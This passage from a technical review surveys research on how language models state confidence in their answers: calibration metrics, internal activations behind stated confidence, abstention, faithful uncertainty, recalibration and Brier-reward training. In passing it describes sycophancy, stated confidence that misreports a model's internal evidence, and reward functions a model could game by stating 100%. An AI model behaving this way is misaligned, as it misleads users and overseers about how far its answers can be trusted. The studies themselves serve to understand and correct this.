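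Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model becomes more confident in an answer because it gave that answer itself. Their MMLU test is somewhat artificial, because three out of four of the model's "own" answers were wrong options that the researchers had inserted. One percentage prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer". But the difference in confidence also appeared when the open models produced their own answers to maths problems and to MMLU questions without options.

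The same study compared the token confidence of each open model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. ECE was 13 points higher on average after the training, and using the chat format added almost 3 more points.

### What could reconcile the results

Model size is the explanation that best fits the two trivia studies. The medical exam study also found lower calibration error in larger models within a single test: above 40% for Phi-3-Mini, above 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and below 10% for GPT-4o. However, in *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, neither ChatGPT-5 nor Gemini 2.5, both large models, showed a significant correlation between confidence and accuracy.

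Question difficulty explains part of the gap in calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 got 92% of its trivia questions right, so it could have stated 95% confidence every time and had an ECE of only 0.03. A small model that also stated 95% every time but got 65% right would have an ECE of 0.30. But stating the same confidence every time always gives an AUROC of 0.5, so easy questions alone can't explain AUROCs above 0.9.

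The small number of distinct values matters more for ranking. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and 92 of the 100 have the same top confidence. Even in the best case, where the other eight are all wrong, AUROC is only 8/30 + ½ × 22/30 = 0.63. This clustering at the top would therefore be enough to keep AUROC roughly in the range that Cacioli measured, however well a model might have ranked its answers on a finer scale. Larger models use more of the scale but still favour round numbers. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the chat models' confidences on LifeEval were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

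The effect of answer format is harder to separate from the other factors. Meyer and colleagues asked for a short answer and a confidence score in one structured response, while in HLE, models give their confidence after writing out an explanation for their answer. Michael and colleagues had models assign a probability to every option, which makes them consider the alternatives. Each of these choices could change how well confidence matches accuracy, and better prompts may improve the match somewhat over a simple one.

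Label errors can make a model look overconfident and lower its AUROC, but they can't explain the ceiling rate, because it is calculated without reference answers. None of these studies varied model size and prompt separately. Testing DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with Cacioli's 524 questions and prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the models, and would provide many more errors than the 17 that the high AUROC values are now based on.

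## What inside the model does a stated confidence reflect?

Comparing stated confidence with accuracy shows how closely the two match, but it doesn't explain what produces the stated number. There are three main explanations. The number may reflect the model's evidence that its answer is right. It may instead reflect the model's readiness to stand by the answer, which depends on more than evidence. Or the model may have learned to write figures such as 90% and 95% because they are common in its training text, in which case the number depends little on the specific answer.

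The 0.92 in the boiler record means something different under each account. If it reflects evidence, it is a reason to believe the answer. If it reflects readiness to answer, it mainly predicts that the model would give a user the same answer rather than say "I don't know". If it reflects only phrasing, it predicts neither whether the answer is correct nor whether the model would give it to a user.

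The best evidence that stated confidence reflects phrasing is that the ratings hardly vary. In one experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B rated 296 of its answers from 0 to 100 and gave 292 of them 100, although only 60% were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites work by Seo and colleagues that traces overconfidence to ratings that depend too little on the answer. Training could also teach a model to sound doubtful without tracking its actual uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) warns that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names something obscure.

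But a constant number doesn't prove that the model lacks information about whether its answers are correct. When Gemma 4 chose from ten labels between "No chance" and "Almost certain" on the same test, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.64 for correctness. The phrasing account fits this model's numerical ratings much better than it fits its labels.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

Experiments on a model's internal activity give stronger evidence that stated confidence is more than a choice of phrasing. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in its own answers to TriviaQA questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing a confidence label, and a final colon, after which the model wrote the label.

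A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activations at the line break after the answer can therefore depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request for a rating, so any confidence signal in them must have formed without that request.

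The team looked for such a signal by changing the activations and watching the rating:

- **Steering.** They took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added it to the activations or subtracted it. At the line break, this raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it worked best later, at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it had no effect.
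- **Patching.** They replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the rating fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the original rating.
- **Swapping.** They moved the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. A swap between two high-confidence questions did not lower it in the same way.
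- **Blocking attention.** Attention is the mechanism through which one token's activations draw on those of earlier tokens. In a short prompt, cutting the final colon off from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, with the effect at earlier layers.

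Together these results suggest that the model assesses the answer as it finishes reading it, stores the result just after it, and retrieves that result when it writes a rating. Kumaran and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. The rating probably doesn't depend only on this stored signal, since patching restored only part of the rating. With the longer label prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between.

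The stored signal also contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the token from which the model generates its answer did not change the stated confidence. The team concludes that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than simply repeating how easily it produced the answer.

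This only partly supports the evidence account. In the same experiment, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so some of the extra content in stated confidence may concern something other than whether the answer is right.

### Commit or abstain

Kumaran's later experiment tests whether stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In the first phase, the model answers a question, and a separate prompt then asks how likely the answer is to be correct. The model replies with one of ten labels or, in another run, a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, the model receives the question and its answer again, without its rating. It then chooses either to commit, which shows the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which changes the response to "I don't know". The first phase never mentions this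 choice.

Kumaran ran the experiment on four models that answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. The questions came from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. For comparison, he recorded token confidence, which here means the probability the model gave to its chosen option after temperature scaling.

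Each kind of confidence can then predict two things about the same answers: whether they are right, and whether the model will abstain. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means the confidence predicts the model's later decision better than it predicts the truth. The two kinds of confidence differ in the SimpleQA results.

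| Model | Stated confidence (label): correctness | Stated confidence (label): abstention | Token confidence: correctness | Token confidence: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Across both tests, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for labels, from −0.05 to +0.25 for numbers, and from −0.06 to +0.14 for token confidence, where it was close to zero on average. The AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 for labels, from 0.50 to 0.68 for numbers, and from 0.62 to 0.80 for token confidence.

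Stated confidence and token confidence predicted abstention about equally well, each with an average AUROC of about 0.73 over the eight combinations of model and test. The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness is larger for stated confidence because it was worse at predicting correctness, with an average AUROC of 0.59 against 0.71 for token confidence.

### Ruling out a simple threshold

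The gap can also be positive when confidence reflects only evidence about correctness. Suppose stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.7. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but noise limits how well it predicts correctness. If its AUROC for correctness is 0.7, the gap is 0.3, even though the model is using its estimate sensibly.

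To test this explanation, Kumaran used token confidence *t* as a stand-in for the model's evidence and fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence *c* from it:

$$c = \alpha + \beta t + \varepsilon$$

The residual ε is the part of stated confidence that token confidence doesn't account for. If stated confidence were just token confidence plus noise from writing down the rating, ε would be that noise. It should then predict neither whether the answer is correct nor a decision the model makes later from a new prompt.

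For labels, ε still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is chance level. When Kumaran reversed the procedure by removing stated confidence from token confidence, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). The simple threshold explanation therefore fails for these models, because stated confidence has a component that predicts whether the model later abstains but is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

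Kumaran interprets that component as readiness to commit, but a mistaken judgement would look the same. If a model rereads a false answer and overestimates how plausible it is, it will rate the answer highly and keep it. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, so the difference between the first two accounts is partly one of terminology. Either way, this component will mislead anyone who reads the score as a probability of being right.

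The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think. The gap for labels was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. But the residual test is weaker for these models, because token confidence is a poor measure of evidence once a model has reasoned to an answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compute both.

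The finding is also limited in how widely it can apply, because AUROC can't exceed 1. If a model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.95 for correctness, the gap can be at most 0.05. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 scored about that high on trivia in the small test by Meyer and colleagues, while no model in Kumaran's experiments scored above 0.77. Readiness to commit may therefore matter most where a model is weak or the questions are hard.

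### Do confidence signals cause abstention?

The results so far are correlations. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for causation by steering Gemma 3 27B's activations towards low or high confidence on multiple-choice questions with "abstain" as a fifth option. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so many of the answers it had withheld were nearly as likely to be correct as those it gave.

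The team derived this direction from token confidence, not stated confidence. They built it by contrasting questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain, which would make the large effect less surprising.

The later experiment avoids this problem. Kumaran derived a direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 from activations just after the answer, before the model had seen any option to abstain. He then removed the part shared with token confidence. Steering towards low confidence along the remaining direction still made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering along the part of the token-confidence direction not shared with stated confidence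 also changed how often the model abstained, so both signals can influence the decision.

Activations at the point where the model finishes its answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Something close to a decision is therefore already present at that point. The written rating and the decision probably both come from the same internal state, rather than the rating causing the decision.

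Kumaran does not identify the cues that the model uses to form this state, although he suggests looking at how easily it generated the answer. Nor does he show which stage of training produced the state. He raises the possibility that training rewards a cautious or confident style regardless of accuracy. He also ran the steering test on stated confidence in only one model, leaving out Gemma 3 because its directions for stated and token confidence were too similar to separate.

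### A model may have better evidence than it reports

Miao and Ungar argue that when a model's stated confidence has a low AUROC, the model often has better information that it fails to use. They studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it.

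A linear probe is trained to find a direction in a model's activations that predicts a given quantity. In Qwen2.5 7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. On new questions, the first explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%. But the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

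A right angle between two probes is weak evidence by itself, because several different directions can predict the same quantity. Miao and Ungar ran a stronger check by removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The activations kept 96% to 99% of their power to predict stated confidence, so the model's estimate of its own accuracy seems to have almost no effect on the confidence it states. Kumaran found a similar separation in the much larger Gemma 4, where the directions for correctness and for the later decision had a cosine similarity of −0.01.

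How the two directions relate also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared them again with a different method, based on average differences between high and low cases. The cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading, because that prompt asks for the rating before the model has written any reasoning.

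These are small models, and they rated whether they could solve a problem, not whether a finished answer was right. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that Gemma 3 stores an assessment after answering. They fit parts of both the first and third accounts, because the evidence exists inside the model but the stated number reflects little of it.

What a stated confidence reflects differs between models. If a model writes 100 nearly every time, it is reasonable to treat the number as only a matter of phrasing. In Gemma 3, the rating reflects a real internal assessment. In the larger models that Kumaran tested, stated confidence is best described as a mixture of some evidence about correctness and a component associated with standing by the answer.

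### Faithful uncertainty

So far the standard for a confidence score has been correctness. Another standard is faithful uncertainty, which means that the certainty an answer expresses matches the model's internal uncertainty. It is unrelated to source faithfulness.

Yona and colleagues propose that models express their doubt because models often can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. A model that expresses its doubt can still give those answers, and doing so requires information only about its own uncertainty, not about whether each answer is true.

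Their measure estimates internal confidence by asking the same question again and counting contradictions. For a claim *A* and *k* new answers,

$$\text{conf}(A) = \frac{\text{number of new answers that do not contradict } A}{k}$$

The certainty that the answer expresses, called its decisiveness or dec(*A*), is the probability that a reader would give to the claim from the wording alone. In practice, another language model estimates it. The faithfulness of a response *R* that makes *n* claims is then

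$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \in R}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers the boiler question from memory, but the manufacturer has shortened the interval from 12 months to six. A tester asks the question ten more times.

| Ten new answers | Original answer | Internal confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
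| All "12 months" | "Every 12 months." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Six "12 months", four "six months" | "Every 12 months." | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No |
| Six "12 months", four "six months" | "Probably every 12 months." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| All "six months" | "Possibly every six months." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

The first answer is wrong even though it meets the standard. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. They may be common in strong models, since DeepSeek Flash consistently repeated several of its trivia errors in the test by Meyer and colleagues. Faithful uncertainty can therefore indicate whether the model would repeat its answer, but it can't replace checking the answer against a reference.

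### Measuring faithful uncertainty

A model that is nearly always confident internally can get a high average faithfulness score by expressing certainty in every answer. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by grouping answers by internal confidence, averaging faithfulness within each group, and weighting the groups equally. Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose expressed certainty is independent of its internal confidence, and report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

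That baseline is exact for a model that always sounds fully certain, but not for every model that ignores its internal confidence. If a model expresses the same certainty *d* every time, and the groups spread evenly from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \int_0^1 |d - c|\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

The score is 0.5 when *d* = 1 and 0.75 when *d* = 0.5. A model that attached the same moderate hedge to every answer would therefore score above the typical range while giving the user no information. Reports of a cMFG score should also include the model's average decisiveness.

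*MetaFaith* (2025), a study across many models and prompts, found that methods for calibrating confidence to correctness can make expressed uncertainty less faithful to the model's internal confidence.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning training alone did not make expressed confidence more faithful. The study tested seven models on maths, science, law and other reasoning tasks. It scored each reasoning step for decisiveness and compared that score with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first estimate combined hidden activations with token probabilities, the second used token probabilities alone, and the third measured agreement among ten resampled continuations.

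| Model | Activation-based estimate | Token probabilities | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

These scores, averaged over five sets of questions, are not comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7, even though they are higher, because Gani and colleagues used a variant called cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. If that range is narrow, even a constant level of certainty can stay close to the internal confidence and score well.

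The three estimates also give different levels of confidence for the same model. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average internal confidence was 0.82 from the activation-based estimate, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from resampling. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55, and the model answered 11% of the questions correctly. The comparison with accuracy is only rough, because the confidence figures describe steps in the reasoning, not final answers. But the decisiveness score was 0.27 below the activation-based estimate and 0.06 below the token-probability estimate, so a claim that a model expresses its uncertainty faithfully is incomplete without the name of the estimate used.

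## Can better prompts, recalibration or training make stated confidence valid?

A developer who finds that a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy can rewrite the prompt, recalibrate the numbers afterwards, or train the model to state better ones. Recalibration can make the numbers match the model's accuracy, but it doesn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A new prompt or further training can improve or worsen the numbers on both counts.

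### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call a questionnaire measurement-invariant if it measures the same quantity in the same way when conditions change. Stated confidence would meet this standard if different ways of asking for it put a model's answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats on Qwen2.5 models, which failed this test because no correlation between formats was above 0.25. One of the five models, which had no instruction training, chose almost only "certain" and "no idea" from five labels, so the team had to drop its ratings from a planned comparison.

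In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on nine models. They kept each answer fixed and used seven prompts to ask for the model's confidence in it. The prompts used different scales or key words ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), or asked for a phrase such as "almost certain". They also tested four other scores, but for those they reworded the request for the answer. Stated confidence changed more with the wording than any of the other scores did. For one GPT-4o answer about a children's TV series, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Some of this variation may come from the rules that turned phrases into numbers. Larger models were steadier, which fits the small shifts that Meyer and colleagues found when they reworded the request to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.

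A confidence score should also depend on what the answer means. Xia and colleagues call a score stable if it stays the same when only the answer's wording changes, and sensitive if it changes when the meaning does. They found that stated confidence was stable but less sensitive than random numbers. In one example, GPT-4o gave 0.90 to several versions of the right answer, "ovary", and 0.95 to the wrong answer, "Fallopian".

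A confidence score can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated one based only on how hard each question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because hard questions produce more wrong answers. Such a score would help a reviewer decide which questions to look at first, but it couldn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

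Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found real models close to this. They gave five open models with seven to nine billion parameters a question and an answer, and had them write only the probability that the answer was correct. On average, the reference answer got just 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, averaging 0.18 for the answer to an unrelated question.

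The way an answer was written affected confidence more than whether it was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative, although both are correct. When Kim and Kang used that alternative as the right answer, confidence was slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Stated confidence against token confidence

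Studies disagree on whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, and Kim and Kang's main experiment suggests why. A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer has a different token confidence after a different prompt. Kim and Kang kept each model's answer, its stated confidence and its grade (right or wrong) fixed. They then computed the answer's token confidence twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct.

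| Score | Average value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence (the same in both comparisons) | – | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than token confidence in one comparison and worse in the other. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the expected calibration errors (ECEs) of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average when the prompt was just the bare question. Switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.287, almost as much as the difference itself. The switch also changed which score had the lower ECE in eight of the 20 combinations. For AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, the difference was 0.145 and the switch changed it by 0.189.

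Most of the change in ranking came from instructions about the form of the answer. Telling the model to give only a short guess raised the AUROC of token confidence by 0.109, while adding the request for a probability changed it by −0.002. Perhaps a model given only the question would often begin with a full sentence, which makes any short answer improbable, right or wrong.

Stated confidence never changed in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show that it is unstable. It does mean that a claim such as "stated confidence is better calibrated than token confidence" is incomplete unless it specifies the text that came before the scored answer. For a system that uses token confidence to decide whether to show its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend computing that confidence with the answer placed after the prompt that produced it.

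### Asking about effort, ability or payoffs

Asking models to rate something other than their confidence may predict their errors better. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks, from coding to moral judgement, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. For most models, effort or ability predicted errors better than confidence did, with higher effort ratings taken as a sign of failure. The best scale for each model beat confidence by 6.7 to 10.1 points of AUROC on average, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were open or proprietary.

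A developer who only replaced "confidence" with "effort" should expect a smaller gain, because effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. Finding the best scale for a given system requires answers that someone has already graded. Averaging all seven ratings did 7 to 12 points worse than using confidence alone. An effort rating of 7 is also not a probability, so the developer would have to convert it before comparing it with an error rate.

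In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) still asked the model for its confidence, but also told it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also listed principles such as truthfulness and humility.

GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions about obscure facts under this prompt. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and followed the payoffs would be right on at least 70% of the answers it gave, but GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%. The prompt was compared with a baseline that ranked answers by stated confidence and showed only the top 56%. Over all questions, the prompt gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.104 against 0.172, but the answers the baseline showed contained slightly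 fewer errors. Stating the payoffs can therefore make a model withhold more answers without making it better at choosing which ones to withhold. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, however, the payoff prompt selected better answers than the baseline.

### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models about four mutually exclusive options one at a time, the confidences added up to far more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use that excess as a correction. Their method is called DINCO, for distractor-normalized coherence. The model writes several alternatives to its answer and rates each in a separate prompt, so it can't adjust the ratings to add up to 100%. A program then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

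$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c)\Bigr)$$

Here $f(c_0)$ is the confidence in the original answer and $f(c)$ is the confidence in an alternative. A small model compares the texts to set the weight $w(c)$, which is low if the alternative repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan, which might put 60% on his having been born in 1980 and also 60% on 1990. If it gave 60% to each of five years, the total would be 300%, and dividing by that total would reduce each year to 20%. A model that had learned the year would rule out the other four and keep its original confidence. The divisor differs from question to question, so two answers that both start at 90% can end up with very different scores. DINCO can therefore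 improve the ranking of answers as well as the scale of their scores.

The full method averages this corrected confidence with agreement among newly sampled answers. The table compares the results with agreement among ten samples and with P(True), the probability a model assigns to the token that confirms its answer.

| Model and questions | Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 |
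| | Agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| | DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| | Agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| | DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| | DINCO with written confidence | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCO clearly improves on P(True), and for Qwen3-8B even 100 samples did not bring agreement up to DINCO's level. But P(True) is a token probability. Only the version in the last row uses stated confidence in the strict sense, and it needs no access to token probabilities. Its ECE is still lower than that of agreement, but its AUROC is much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.697 for this version and 0.748 for agreement. A company that receives only text from its model provider would therefore rank answers better by asking each question ten times and measuring how often the answers agree.

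The correction also can't detect a wrong answer when the model gives the alternatives low confidence. If a model gives high confidence to a wrong birth year and low confidence to the other years, its corrected confidence in the wrong year will stay high.

### What recalibration can and can't repair

Recalibration leaves the model and the prompt alone. A tester collects answers with their stated confidences, marks each one right or wrong, and fits a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy. The simplest map replaces each stated value with the share of those answers that were right. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

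$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Isotonic regression instead fits a series of steps that may rise or stay level but never fall.

Suppose a model states only two values over 1,000 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 630 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |

ECE falls from 0.265 to zero on these answers. The new scores are useful to someone weighing the harm an error could do, because a score of 0.70 now means about a 70% chance of being right. But AUROC stays at 0.56. If a developer sends every answer scored below 0.5 to a reviewer, the reviewer gets 100 answers, which include 60 of the 330 errors. The other 270 errors have the same score as 630 right answers.

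Any strictly increasing map *g* preserves the ranking of answers by confidence. For a right answer with confidence $s^+$ and a wrong one with confidence $s^-$, $g(s^+) > g(s^-)$ exactly when $s^+ > s^-$, and the new scores are tied exactly when the old ones were. AUROC depends only on which score in each such pair is higher, or whether they are tied, so it doesn't change.

Recalibration can remove the reliability term of the Brier score, but the resolution term depends on which answers share a value, and a strictly increasing map doesn't change that. In the example, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.285 to 0.213, while stating 0.67 for every answer would give 0.221.

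If a model's stated confidence is the same for every answer, recalibration can only replace it with another constant, so AUROC stays at 0.5. The small models in Cacioli's saturation study come close to this.

Some recalibration maps do change the ranking. Isotonic regression gives different scores the same value wherever its curve is flat, and a decreasing map would reverse the order of a score that was higher on wrong answers. Fitting a map for each subject can improve the overall ranking by lowering every score in subjects where the model does badly. That improvement comes from knowing the subject, and the order within each subject stays the same.

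A map also stops working when conditions change. Kim and Kang fitted maps for token confidence measured after one prompt, then applied them to token confidence in the same answers measured after the other prompt. The Brier score was worse than with the map fitted for that prompt in all 20 combinations. With isotonic regression, it was worse by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. They did not run this test on stated confidence, but its weak correlations across formats suggest it would have the same problem.

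A recalibration map can be wrong for harder questions even if the prompt stays the same. A map that turns 0.95 into 0.70 is 30 points too high if the model gets only 40% of its 0.95-confidence answers right on those questions. Michael and colleagues found that confidence often falls too little as questions get harder. The map's accuracy also depends on the sample used to build it. If 70 of 100 marked answers at a given confidence are right, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 61% to 79%.

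### Why a Brier reward favours the true probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, each gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. Developers of reasoning models often set the reward to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p*, whatever confidence *q* the model states, so the reward doesn't favor stating 60% over 99%.

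Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and *z* = 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The model is right with probability *p* and then receives $1 - (1-q)^2$. Otherwise it receives $-q^2$. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = p\bigl(1 - (1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the second term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The reward is then $p^2$, which rises with *p*, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

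Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0%. Damani and colleagues also point out that some other scoring rules would spoil the incentive to be right. Take the logarithmic score, which adds log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. With *q* = *p*, the expected total is

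$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is 0 when *p* = 0 and about −0.19 when *p* = 0.5. A model would therefore do better giving an answer that is certainly wrong than one with an even chance of being right.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some recent methods use rewards that are not proper scoring rules, so a model may maximize its reward by stating something other than the true probability. For example, suppose the penalty is the absolute error |*q* − *z*|, where *q* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is lowest at *q* = 1 whenever *p* is above one half. A model trained to minimize this penalty should state 100% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

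### Results inside and outside the training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

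| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

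The Brier reward barely reduced accuracy and raised AUROC from chance to 0.69, which no strictly increasing map of the original scores could have done. The ranking also held up on the other question sets, but calibration did not. An ECE of 0.21 is far better than 0.46 but still large. Part of the reason may be that a missing paragraph is an obvious cue for low confidence on HotpotQA, while trivia questions have no similar cue.

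Even on HotpotQA, the ECE of 0.03 makes the result look better than it is. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for stating 0.62 for every answer. The token confidence of the model trained on correctness alone ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72, though its ECE was 0.36.

The Brier-trained model in the same study writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of its improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the team told the Brier-trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09.

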